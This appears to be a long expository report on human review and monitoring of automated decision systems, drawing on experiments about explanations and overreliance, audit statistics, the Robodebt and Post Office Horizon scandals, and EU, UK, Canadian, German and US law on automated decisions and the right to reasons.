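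Showing reviewers the system's reasons may not reduce errors, even though a bad reason should reveal a bad output. Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested this by having people judge the sentiment of reviews and answer law school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, and did not make the people and the AI together more accurate. Sargeant and colleagues cite several other experiments with the same result.

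An explanation can make a model's mistakes harder to notice. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021) reports experiments in which people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Those who could see how the model worked were worse at noticing when it was badly wrong about an unusual apartment. The researchers suspected that the extra detail was too much to take in.

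Explanations can make reviewers more accurate overall but worse at catching the system's errors. Suppose a system gets 90 of 100 yes-or-no cases right, and a reviewer accepts 80% of its outputs, whether they are right or wrong. The reviewer catches 2 of the 10 errors but wrongly overturns 18 correct outputs, leaving 26 errors. If explanations raise acceptance to 90%, the reviewer catches only 1 error but wrongly overturns only 9 correct outputs, leaving 18 errors. The total has fallen, but the reviewer catches half as many of the system's errors, and the system alone would have made only 10. In a 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that people gained more from AI that gave explanations. Higher acceptance may partly explain this, because the comparison was with people working alone.

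An explanation can help a reviewer catch errors if checking it is easier than redoing the task. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023), people solved mazes with an AI that was sometimes wrong. In hard mazes, they accepted its wrong answers less often when an explanation made a wrong route easy to spot. A reviewer can't check a defendant's risk score this way, because knowing that prior arrests raised the score doesn't show whether they raised it by the right amount.

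Reviewers may also need to learn when to trust the system. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case. When participants received both explanations and this feedback, the person and AI together did 0.30 standard deviations better than the better of the two alone, compared with 0.31 worse when participants received only explanations. The 0.30 gain is based on 24 results and could be due to chance, and none of the experiments assigned feedback at random.

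An earlier experiment had done so, and feedback made things worse. Green and Chen, in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, tested several arrangements on 1,156 people judging bail cases and 732 judging loans. In this table, 0 means no better than people without the model's estimate, and 1 means as good as the model alone:

| Arrangement | Bail | Loans |
|---|---|---|
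| See the case and the estimate together | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| Predict first, then see the estimate and revise | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| See both together, then learn the outcome | 0.01 | 0.33 |

After learning the first outcome, many people started predicting risks of 0% or 100%, as if the outcomes were certain. This may explain why the two findings differ. Knowing a bird's species is enough to tell whether the AI was right, but one defendant's behaviour is very weak evidence of whether 30% was a good estimate. Berger and colleagues also warn that noisy feedback makes learning harder. To judge uncertain predictions, reviewers probably need results from many similar cases at once, such as how many of the defendants rated at 30% missed a court date.

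### Approving decisions and supervising them

Most of these experiments gave a person the final say on every case, but "human review" can also mean that someone watches a system that runs by itself. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes these roles by what happens if the person does nothing. A loan officer's role is *constitutive* if no loan is granted until the officer approves it, and *corrective* if the system grants loans by default and the officer can step in. Only the corrective arrangement is full automation in the sense used here.

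How a reviewer can correct errors also depends on when they act. A supervisor watching live can stop a particular decision, while one who reads the logs each week can only change later ones. A person can also set limits in advance. For example, nobody can intervene in a car's emergency braking as it happens, but someone can adjust its sensitivity before the car is driven.

Baum and Laux argue that a well-prepared supervisor may protect people better than someone who has to approve every case and does so without thinking. They also see a conflict in giving one person both jobs, because that person would oversee a process they help to run. The choice between approval and supervision should depend partly on how much harm a missed case would do. A payment waits if the approver is away, but a wrong decision to stop a payment takes effect if the supervisor is away.

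Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, compare the phrase "human in the loop" to greenwashing, because it makes a system sound safe without specifying what the person sees, when they can step in or whether their involvement changes anything. They cite Ben Green's argument that policies requiring human oversight let agencies adopt flawed algorithms and avoid accountability for the resulting harm. Legal rules that apply only to fully automated decisions can make it more tempting to add a reviewer in name only.

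The 2024 meta-analysis found losses relative to the AI alone, which doesn't justify Wilson and colleagues' inference that better models may lead to poorer outcomes. A person with an excellent AI may do worse than that AI and still make far fewer errors than a person with a mediocre one. But Wilson and colleagues give sound practical advice when they recommend asking what effect the person is supposed to have, and what evidence there is that they have it.

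### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs enough time to examine each case. A reviewer who has to get through 300 loan files in a seven-and-a-half-hour day has 90 seconds for each. That may be enough to check that a form is complete, but not to judge whether an applicant can repay.

The most important requirement is probably that the reviewer has information the system lacks. Otherwise the reviewer can only weigh the same facts differently, and the bail experiments suggest that people often weigh them worse. A loan officer, for example, might get new information by phoning the applicant to ask about a missed payment.

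Reviewers must be able to overrule the system in practice. If they have to justify every change in writing but not an approval, approving is easier. The number of overrides doesn't show whether the review works, since the Wisconsin judge often went against the risk tool and its recommendations still made no difference to accuracy.

It is hard to give reviewers feedback on results when the system makes few errors. If it makes one error in 1,000 cases and a reviewer checks 200 a day, the reviewer will see an error about once a week and may stop looking. Airport security has the same problem, so some X-ray machines insert false images of weapons into scans of real bags to keep screeners alert and count how many they catch. An agency could likewise insert wrong decisions into a reviewer's cases, provided it removed them before they took effect.

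Reviewers also seem to do better if they make up their own minds before seeing the output. In the second experiment by Green and Chen, this was the most accurate arrangement for both bail and loans. Compared with showing the case and the estimate together, it also reduced by 81.5% the racial difference in how strongly a higher estimate influenced people. It costs more, though, because the reviewer has to do the whole job each time.

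### Keeping a reviewer who does not improve accuracy

A reviewer may be worth keeping even if the number of errors stays the same or rises. Green and Chen point to procedural justice, which requires decisions to be fair, consistent, correctable and ethical as well as accurate. Someone who loses a benefit may want to tell their side to a person who can change the decision. A reviewer can also consider a circumstance that nobody thought to include in the form.

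Another reason to have a human reviewer is that an official who signs a decision can be held responsible for it, but this works only if the official had real control. Green and Chen cite research suggesting that automated systems can act as a "moral buffer", making people feel less responsible for what they do. Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) uses its title phrase for people who take the blame when a system they barely controlled goes wrong. A nominal reviewer can end up in that position, which is unfair to the reviewer and lets the people who designed or bought the system avoid blame.

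A hearing doesn't require someone to review every decision. In the example of 1,000 benefit claims, universal review raised the number of errors from 50 to 60. Suppose the agency instead reviews decisions only when claimants ask, and 40 do, half of whom received wrong decisions. A reviewer as accurate as before would correct 12 errors and overturn about one correct decision, leaving 39 errors. Review on request leaves fewer errors because people often know when a decision about them is wrong. It helps much less when someone wrongly refused a loan can't tell that the refusal was wrong, and it doesn't help a woman who never saw the job advertisement.

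## Monitoring a trusted system and withdrawing trust

An agency that reviews decisions only on request needs another way to find errors nobody reports. A system that passed its tests before launch can get worse because the cases change, an engineer updates the software, or staff start using the output for untested purposes. If nobody explains individual decisions, the operator has to detect such problems from records of the system's inputs, outputs and outcomes.

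### What to watch

The most direct check is to audit a random sample of decisions. An auditor works out the right answer to each case and compares it with the system's answer. The right answers have to come from outside the system, because an auditor who applies the same rule as the software can find mistakes in its arithmetic but not in the rule. Auditors also make mistakes. If they wrongly mark one correct decision in 1,000 as an error, a system that makes one error in 1,000 will look about twice as bad as it is.

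Complaints cost less to collect and can reveal problems that no auditor was looking for. But people complain only if they know about a decision, suspect a mistake and have the energy to object, so a fall in complaints may mean that the system has improved or that people have given up complaining. Reversals on appeal are stronger evidence, though an agency can keep their number low by settling its weakest cases before the hearing. The reason for a reversal matters more than the number of reversals, because a clerk's error in typing someone's income affects one case, while a ruling that the formula is unlawful casts doubt on every decision that used it.

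Changes in inputs can give the earliest warning because the operator doesn't have to wait for results. Staff at a sorting plant might notice that the software is passing twice as many letters to keyers as it did last week, though this may only mean that people are posting Christmas cards. Errors can also rise while the inputs look normal, as a lender's might in a recession.

An overall error rate can hide a serious problem in a small group. Suppose auditors check 5,000 cases, 100 of them from one minority, and the error rate is 1 in 1,000 for everyone. If the minority's rate rises to 1 in 50, the expected number of errors in the sample rises only from 5 to about 7, which looks like chance. Auditors can check extra cases from the minority to detect the change, but they will get more false alarms if they compare many groups. With 20 groups and a 5% chance of a false alarm for each, they should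 expect one false alarm even if nothing is wrong.

Near misses are errors that somebody caught, or that happened to do no harm. The near collision at Yaizu, for example, exposed the danger of conflicting instructions before the accident over Überlingen. Counts of near misses are hard to interpret because a rise may mean more danger or more honest reporting, and a count of zero may mean that staff have stopped reporting them.

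### How many errors should trigger an investigation

Suppose a system makes 1 error in 1,000 cases when its operator validates it, and auditors then check 5,000 random cases a month. They should find five errors on average. If the errors are independent, the chance of finding exactly *k* is very close to

*P*(*k*) = 5ᵏ × e⁻⁵/*k*!

Adding up these chances shows how often luck alone would set off an alarm. The same calculation with an average of 10 or 15 errors shows how often the alarm would catch a real deterioration:

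| Errors needed to trigger an investigation | Chance of a false alarm each month | Average time between false alarms | Chance of an alarm in a month if the error rate doubles | Chance if it triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 or more | 13.3% | 7½ months | 78% | 98% |
| 10 or more | 3.2% | 2 years 7 months | 54% | 93% |
| 12 or more | 0.5% | 15 years | 30% | 82% |

Ten errors is a reasonable trigger for an investigation that takes a few people a few days. The operator would have about a one in three chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Ten is too low for shutting the system down automatically, but the auditors can check another 5,000 cases before the operator decides whether to do so. The chance that luck would produce ten or more errors in both samples is about 1 in 1,000.

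A trigger of ten errors would miss a doubled error rate nearly half the time in any one month. Adding up three months of errors works better. The auditors would then expect 15 errors in 15,000 cases, and a trigger of 24 would catch a doubled rate 89% of the time, with a 2% chance of a false alarm. Three separate monthly checks with a trigger of ten would catch it about as often, but with a 9% chance of a false alarm.

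The starting error rate must also be chosen carefully. If 1 in 1,000 was only the upper bound from a short test, and the true rate was 1 in 5,000, auditors would normally find one error a month. The error rate could then rise fivefold without reaching the lowest trigger in the table. The count also treats all errors alike, so any error that could have killed somebody needs its own investigation, even if the month's total is low.

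### Robodebt

Australia's Department of Human Services, which Services Australia has since replaced, paid benefits through a program called Centrelink, and the amount often depended on what a person earned in each fortnight. From 2015 to 2019 the department looked for overpayments with an increasingly automated process that became known as Robodebt. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how it worked:

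1. The department took the person's annual earnings from tax records.
2. It divided them evenly among the fortnights of the year.
3. It compared the average with the income the person had reported for each fortnight.
4. If the average was higher, it invited the person to show that they had not under-reported their income.
5. If they failed to show this, it demanded repayment.

Averaging annual income works for someone with a steady wage, but many people on benefits don't have one. In The Conversation's *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, an expert who reported to the later Royal Commission explains that averaging is a particular problem for students because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide. Suppose a student claims benefits from July to December while earning nothing, then works from January to June for A$2,000 a fortnight. The student earns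 A$26,000 over the year, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight, and so seems to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits. If each extra dollar of income reduced the benefit by 50 cents (a simplified rule), the department would demand A$6,500 that the student didn't owe.

In *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration*, Meers, Durvasula and colleagues describe the checks the department removed. Previously, a compliance officer asked the person for payslips. If these didn't settle the matter, the officer generally used legal powers to get fortnightly payroll records from the employer. Guidelines allowed averaging only after the officer had tried "every possible means" of finding the actual income. Under the new process, the department stopped asking employers, and the software averaged the tax data whenever people didn't supply their own figures. Some of the pay was up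 to six financial years old, and nobody had warned people to keep their payslips. Some people had moved and never received the letter.

The manual process had therefore passed doubtful cases to someone who could find out the answer. When a payslip was missing, Robodebt decided the case without it. This also let the department handle far more cases. Officers had investigated about 20,000 cases a year, but the new system sent about 20,000 letters a week, and the department expected to make 783,000 assessments in 2016–17.

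The department ran a pilot but never established that averaging was accurate enough to use as the normal way of calculating debts. Testing this should have been easy, because its old case files held payroll records that officers had collected for people whose annual earnings the department also knew. It could have calculated each debt from the payroll records and again by averaging the annual earnings, then counted the differences. The Register's *Ombudsman slams Centrelink debt recovery system* (2017) reported that testing was inadequate and that the agency knew averaging was risky.

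### Why the warnings did not stop Robodebt

By late 2016 the scheme was facing heavy public criticism, and the department (DHS) paused it in January 2017. That April, the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, published *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017). He criticised the unclear letters, poor support and weak planning, but judged the debts accurate "based on the information which is available to DHS at the time". The software was applying its rule correctly, but the rule was wrong, and the audit had no independent answers to check the debts against.

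The other signals were also easy to misread. Glenn's office received 241 complaints about these debts in the three months to January 2017. The department had sent debt notices under the system to 126,571 people in 2016, so roughly one complaint was made for every 500 people, although the periods don't match exactly. Critics pointed out that about 20% of the people who responded had no debt, and called this the error rate. Glenn rejected the term because manual investigations had produced a similar figure. He was right that a letter asking about a discrepancy is not yet a wrong debt. But the figure covered only people who had been in contact with the department, and averaging was most dangerous for those who never replied.

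The similarity between the two figures might also have raised doubts, because officers had investigated only the highest-risk discrepancies, about 20,000 out of 300,000 a year, while Robodebt was meant to go through all of them. With so many weaker cases, one would expect more people to owe nothing. False debts may explain why the figures were still similar, though the published figures aren't enough to confirm this.

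The Ombudsman also lacked honest information. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found in 2026 that one senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman's investigation, and that another had misled a second department while the proposal was on its way to Cabinet in 2015. The Commission found no corrupt conduct by the four other people it investigated. Lawyers had advised as early as 2014 that averaging might be inconsistent with social security law. The system resumed after the Ombudsman's report and ran until late 2019, shortly after the government's Solicitor-General advised that parts of the process were unlawful.

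By then, the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). It had continued even though the Administrative Appeals Tribunal had repeatedly ruled against averaging. The judge noted many documented deaths connected to a Robodebt claim. The government cancelled the debts and repaid the money. A first settlement in 2021 added about A$112 million, and in June 2026 the court approved another A$475 million for about 125,000 registered claimants, according to Garbutt-Young's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*.

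A Royal Commission reported in July 2023. *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, a statement by Australian Prime Minister Albanese, quotes its conclusion that the scheme was "crude and cruel" and "neither fair nor legal". The commission also blamed the bodies that should have stopped the scheme. *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA, quotes the commissioner's dismay that the Ombudsman, the tribunal and two other oversight bodies had not presented "any hindrance" to it.

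CDOTrends' *The Robodebt Scandal* quotes the commission's view that removing the human element was "a key factor in the harm it did". That is true of removing the officers who obtained payroll records, but keeping a person only to approve the averaged figure would have helped very little. From July 2015, before the software was ready, staff applied the new approach by hand to 100,000 discrepancies, and the people affected could still get a false debt even though a human made the decision.

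### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

The British Post Office introduced Horizon, accounting software supplied by Fujitsu, in 1999. Sub-postmasters, who run local branches, had to make their cash and stock match its figures. If they couldn't, the Post Office often held them responsible for the shortfall, and it could prosecute them itself. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* counts more than 700 convictions between 2000 and 2015. In 2019 the High Court found that Horizon contained defects that could create apparent shortfalls, as GRIP's *Pressure grows to rethink UK legal stance on computer evidence* reports. Parliament quashed hundreds of the convictions in 2024.

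Software can be right nearly all the time and still be poor evidence against a particular person. In a hypothetical network, 10,000 branches each submit one account a month, and the software creates a false shortfall in one account in 10,000, or 12 a year. If theft causes another 12 shortfalls a year, half of all shortfalls are software errors, even though 99.99% of accounts are free of them. A prosecutor therefore needs to know how often a *shortfall* is genuine, which the overall error rate doesn't show.

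The law made it harder to question computer evidence. Since 2000, courts in England and Wales have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, had recommended this in 1997. According to GRIP, the Post Office told the commission in a 1995 letter that prosecuting would be difficult unless courts presumed computer evidence to be accurate.

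Counsel's *The presumption that computers are reliable* explains that, in principle, a defendant needs only a little contrary evidence before the prosecution has to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the computer was reliable. But sub-postmasters could see only that the figures didn't match. The Post Office and Fujitsu held the technical records containing evidence of a fault, and a defendant needed some reason to suspect a fault to argue for access to them. Green, in *The justice system’s role in non disclosure of Horizon material*, argues that the courts made this worse, and describes secret hearings in which Post Office lawyers argued that disclosing material about Horizon would not be in the public interest. The investigators were little help. Public Law Project's *How can government avoid the next Horizon scandal* cites one who told the public inquiry that he wasn't "technically minded"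 enough to question the software.

In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice opened a 12-week call for evidence on the presumption, according to New Law Journal's *Computer evidence under scrutiny* (2025). No reform seems to have followed yet. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a research project that responded to the call, proposes shifting the burden of proof to the party relying on the software.

Nearly all modern evidence passes through a computer, so many straightforward trials would become slow and expensive if the prosecution had to prove the reliability of every phone bill and till receipt. A narrower rule would make an organisation disclose its software's known faults, error reports and records of changes before it could rely on that software against someone. This would have helped the sub-postmasters without requiring an expert witness for each receipt.

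### An unvalidated system and a protected one

Robodebt's method was unsuitable from the first day for many of the people it covered, and anyone who knew the rule could have seen why. A student who was told "We divided your annual pay by 26" would have known at once what had gone wrong, but Glenn found that many people didn't realise the department would average their income. Nobody could find Horizon's fault by reading a simple rule, because the system could produce correct accounts for one branch and a false shortfall for another. Somebody had to compare cases and examine the technical records, and the Post Office kept those records from the people with most reason to look.

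Both organisations made the person with less information disprove the computer's figure, and could then mistake a failure to disprove it for confirmation. Savings and conviction counts therefore can't be used to measure accuracy. If a department counts unanswered letters as debts, its savings will rise when letters go to old addresses. A prosecutor who treats each conviction as proof that the software works will become more confident with every wrongful conviction.

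### When to suspend a system

An operator under pressure will find reasons to keep going, so it should agree on the rules before launch:

1. Name a person who can stop the system and whose budget doesn't depend on its savings.
2. Investigate when audits reach the agreed number of errors, and suspend the system if a second sample confirms the rise.
3. Suspend at once if there is good evidence that the rule itself is wrong or unlawful, whatever the error count.
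4. Stop only the affected part if the operator can show where the fault ends. Otherwise stop all of it.
5. Stop enforcing decisions that people are disputing.
6. Restart only after testing the repaired system against independent answers, and then go back and correct the earlier decisions.

Under the third rule, one adverse ruling need not end a programme for good, because a tribunal can be wrong. But an agency that disagrees should appeal and get an answer that applies to everyone. The worst response is to correct one person's debt while sending out thousands more on the same basis. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a system for alerting senior officials to tribunal cases that raise significant legal issues. It also recommended that staff should not pursue a debt while it is under review or in dispute, unless the law expressly allows them to.

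Suspending a system can also cause harm, and sometimes the faulty system is safer than the alternative. After Überlingen, airlines kept flying with the version of TCAS II that sometimes failed to reverse a bad advisory, because switching it off would have exposed them to the collisions it did prevent. Pausing Robodebt, by contrast, would mostly have delayed collecting money, including some that people did not owe. The January 2017 pause was the right decision, but the department used it to improve letters and screens, then restarted the system without establishing that the averaged debts were correct.

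### Records and people able to take over

To reconstruct a decision, an investigator needs the inputs as they were at the time, the software version, the output, and any later change to the record, including who made it. The operator should keep all this for as long as anyone can enforce or challenge the decision. Robodebt wrongly put that duty on the public, who were expected to produce payslips from years earlier that nobody had told them to keep. Records should also be available to the person disputing the decision, such as a defendant, or to an expert acting for them.

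Investigators also need to know what the operator's staff knew. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court judge saw little evidence that ministers and senior officials had known Robodebt was unlawful, and thought a "stuff-up" more likely than a conspiracy. New evidence later emerged from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, and in the 2026 settlement the claimants added a claim of deliberate or reckless abuse of public office. Some of the Royal Commission's recommendations address this problem. For example, within three months of receiving draft legal advice, the social services department should either have it finalised or document why not, which makes it harder to leave unwelcome advice in draft.

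Finally, somebody has to do the work when the system stops. At their old rate of 20,000 cases a year, the department's officers would have needed more than three years to get through one month of Robodebt's assessments. The department's only realistic fallback was to stop sending letters and investigate the strongest cases by hand. That is acceptable for old debts, but not for a service people need every day, such as benefit payments. An operator paying benefits could keep an earlier version of the software ready, or pay everyone the previous month's amount and correct it later.

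Staff also lose skills they don't use. The US Postal Service's keyers stay in practice because the machines send them difficult addresses all day, but an officer who has only approved software's calculations for five years may no longer know how to do them. An operator can have such staff work through a few complete cases each week without seeing the system's answer. If it chooses the cases at random, the staff's answers can also count toward the monthly audit.

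## What the law allows without a person or a reason

A system can pass its tests and its audits and still be illegal to run without a person, or without telling people why it decided as it did. In the European Union, the main rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. An operator can work through it in this order:

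1. Does the decision have a legal effect on someone, or a similarly significant one? If not, Article 22 doesn't apply.
2. Is the decision solely automated? If a person has real influence on the outcome, Article 22 doesn't apply.
3. Does an exception apply? The operator may automate the decision fully if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented.
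4. Which safeguards follow? Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can have a human intervene, put their side and contest the decision. A law that authorises the automation has to include suitable safeguards of its own.

The operator may base a fully automated decision on sensitive data, such as data on health or religion, only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest.

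The GDPR covers only personal data, so it doesn't apply to TCAS II, which works with distances and altitudes. A mail-sorting machine does read names and addresses, but a misrouted letter seldom has a significant effect. In joint guidelines from 2018, Europe's data protection authorities said that targeted advertisements usually have no significant effect either, but that they can, for example if someone in financial difficulty keeps seeing offers of high-interest loans. There is little doubt that decisions on loans themselves are significant, because the preamble to the GDPR gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

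### When a score counts as the decision

Lenders often buy credit scores from an agency. The agency could say that it only supplied a number, and the lender could say that it didn't know how the agency had calculated the score. The EU's Court of Justice closed this gap in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency.

A lender refused a loan to an applicant, OQ. The credit agency SCHUFA told OQ the score and described its method in general terms, but it treated the factors and their weights as a trade secret and said that its customers made the decisions. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to a refusal. The Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise OQ could get no explanation, because the agency would not count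 as the decision-maker and the lender didn't have the information. The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition, so an operator can violate it even if nobody complains.

The ruling doesn't specify how heavily a lender must rely on a score for the score to count as the decision. If a lender refuses 98% of applicants who score below 60, the score plainly determines the outcome. If it refuses 55% of them and looks closely at every applicant's income, the agency that produced the score has a good argument that the lender made the decision.

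*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites *Mobley v. Workday*, in which a federal court in California considered a claim that a company supplying software to screen job applicants had acted as the employer's agent. The court allowed the claim to proceed but did not decide whether it was correct.

### What an explanation has to contain

The GDPR also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such a decision. In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled on what this means in a case about another credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because they had failed the agency's automated credit assessment.

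The court held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied to their data. A complicated formula or a detailed description of every step would not suffice, because the customer couldn't understand either. It might be enough to tell the customer to what extent different data would have changed the result.

An agency can give that answer by rerunning its system with changed inputs, even if nobody can interpret the model, but it would struggle to do so if it had kept no record of the original inputs. So the ruling doesn't impose the ban Robbins wants on using opaque models for decisions that need a reason.

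Trade secrets are no longer a complete defence either. An agency that wants to protect one has to show the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the agency's interest against the customer's.

### The proposed changes to Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments. The campaign group European Digital Rights (EDRi) objected in *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026) that the new version would replace a prohibition with limited exceptions.

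The most practical change is to the contract exception. Under the 2018 guidelines, full automation isn't necessary if the operator has an effective and less intrusive alternative. An employer with tens of thousands of applications may have no such alternative, but a lender with fifty a week could read them. The Commission's version would let that lender rely on the exception even though a person could make the decision.

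The member states, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, have resisted part of this. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that an early Council text seemed to drop the change to the structure of Article 22. A later draft from 21 May, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), again describes a right not to be subject to such decisions. But under its preamble, a lender may still automate a decision that a human could make, though if several automated methods are equally effective, it should choose the least intrusive. If that passage survives, the contract exception will become much wider even though the right keeps its wording.

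The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that negotiations between the institutions can start only once the European Parliament also has a position. Parliament's talks have paused because of a split in its largest group, the EPP, according to *Digital Omnibus* by the Swedish employers' federation, Svenskt Näringsliv. For now, the existing Article 22 and the court's rulings on it apply.

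### Oversight and explanation under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems whose uses it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists many of these uses, including assessing people's creditworthiness, deciding who gets public benefits, and targeting job advertisements. The list therefore covers part of what ad servers do, although Doshi-Velez and Kim put ad servers among the systems that need no explanation. The entry on credit excludes software that detects financial fraud, one of Robbins's examples of a harmless opaque system.

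Article 14 requires the developer to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. These people must be able to understand its limits, watch for automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article requires a person to approve every decision, and a supervisor who can step in may be enough. The exception is a system that identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, for which two people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

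Article 86 gives the person affected a right to an explanation of the AI system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies only if the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The decision doesn't have to be solely automated, so an organisation can't avoid the duty to explain by adding a human reviewer.

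An amending law has delayed much of this, including the oversight duties in Articles 14 and 26. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the uses in Annex III.

It is less clear whether people can already use Article 86. It belongs to a different chapter, which began to apply on 2 August 2026 under the original timetable, so on a literal reading they can. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies systems as high-risk is among those postponed. A lender could argue that the right covers no systems until December 2027.

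### Britain, Canada and Germany

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, permits most significant decisions in Britain to be solely automated. An operator no longer has to qualify for an exception and needs only an ordinary legal basis for using the data, such as its legitimate business interests. It must tell people about the decision and let them make their case, get a human to intervene, and contest the outcome. Stricter conditions, similar to the European ones, remain for decisions based on sensitive data.

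Because the safeguards apply only if no person was meaningfully involved, operators will argue about what counts as involvement. Discrimination law applies whether or not a person was involved. Sargeant and colleagues argue that if an automated system abstains more often on one ethnic group's applications, leaving them to unaided loan officers, the slower and less consistent procedure can itself count as a disadvantage under the Equality Act 2010, even for applicants who get the loan. The lender would then have to show that the arrangement was a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim.

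Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers federal departments, not private lenders. A department answers a questionnaire that puts its system on one of four levels, depending largely on how serious the effects of its decisions are, how long they last and how hard they are to reverse. Software may decide alone at levels 1 and 2, but a human must make the final decision at levels 3 and 4.

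The directive's duty to explain also increases with the level, but it starts at a lower level than the requirement to involve a person. At level 1, the department can publish a general explanation of common results on its website. At level 2, a decision can still be made without a person, but someone refused a benefit or service can ask for an explanation. At the top two levels, the department has to supply one with every refusal.

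In Germany, the type of decision matters more than its effects. Under section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act, an authority may issue a binding decision entirely by machine only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has no discretion and no latitude in assessing the facts. A machine might set a fee from a fixed table, for example, but could not decide whether hardship justifies waiving it. For a scheme like Robodebt, the requirement of legal permission would have been more useful than the limit on discretion, because income averaging involved no discretion but had no proper basis in law.

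Germany has a separate rule for tax, which comes close to abstention. Software may assess a tax return by itself unless something calls for an official to look at it. Filters pick out the risky returns. The law also requires officials to check a random selection, which lets the tax office estimate what the filters miss. The law bars the authorities from publishing details of the filters if that could help people evade tax.

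German law also explicitly allows some decisions to be issued without reasons. Authorities normally have to give reasons for written decisions, but the same Act exempts those issued in large numbers or by machine if the circumstances of the case don't call for reasons. It also exempts a decision that gives the applicant what they asked for and doesn't affect anyone else's rights.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

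American federal law has no general equivalent of Article 22, but it has required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rules, Regulation B, a lender must notify an applicant of a refusal within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The lender must either state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score isn't specific enough.

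The official commentary on Regulation B describes one way to find the reasons in a scoring system. For each factor, the lender compares the applicant's points with the average among people who only just qualified:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just qualified | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 15 | 40 | 25 |
| Income | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| Time in current job | 12 | 14 | 2 |

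With these invented figures, the principal reasons are payment history and income. A neural network has no such points to compare, so the lender has to estimate how much each factor contributed, and the estimate may be wrong. The statute and Regulation B still require the lender to give reasons, and they make no exception for any kind of model. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the agency responsible for the regulation, said that a lender couldn't justify vague reasons by claiming that its model was too complicated to understand.

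However, the lender has to name only a factor, and needn't say how or why it counted against the applicant. "Length of residence" is an acceptable reason, even though the applicant has to guess whether it was too short. The Austrian phone customer is entitled to more than the name of a factor.

### One refused loan under three sets of rules

Suppose someone applies online for a loan of 5,000 euros, pounds or dollars. The lender's software combines the applicant's income and debts with a score from a credit agency and refuses the loan within seconds. No employee sees the application.

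| | EU | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| May software refuse the loan alone? | Only under an exception | Yes, with safeguards, unless it uses sensitive data | Yes |
| What can the applicant learn? | How the lender used their data, in terms they can understand | That software decided, and the logic involved | The principal reasons |
| Can the applicant have a person reconsider? | Yes | Yes | No general federal right |

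In the EU, the lender would probably rely on the contract exception or on consent. Consent is a weak basis if the applicant has no other way to apply, because the GDPR requires it to be freely given. If the credit score largely determined the lender's decision, the applicant can also demand an explanation from the credit agency. The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, adds a right to an explanation and a human review whenever the credit assessment involved automated processing.

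In the UK, the lender can use the same software without having to qualify for an exception. If information from a credit agency led to the refusal, the Consumer Credit Act 1974 requires the lender to say so and name the agency. Britain's version of the GDPR also lets the applicant ask about the software's logic. British courts may take the two European rulings into account but don't have to follow them.

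In the US, the applicant gets reasons but may never reach a human. If the agency's report contributed to the refusal, the Fair Credit Reporting Act entitles the applicant to a free copy and lets them dispute errors.

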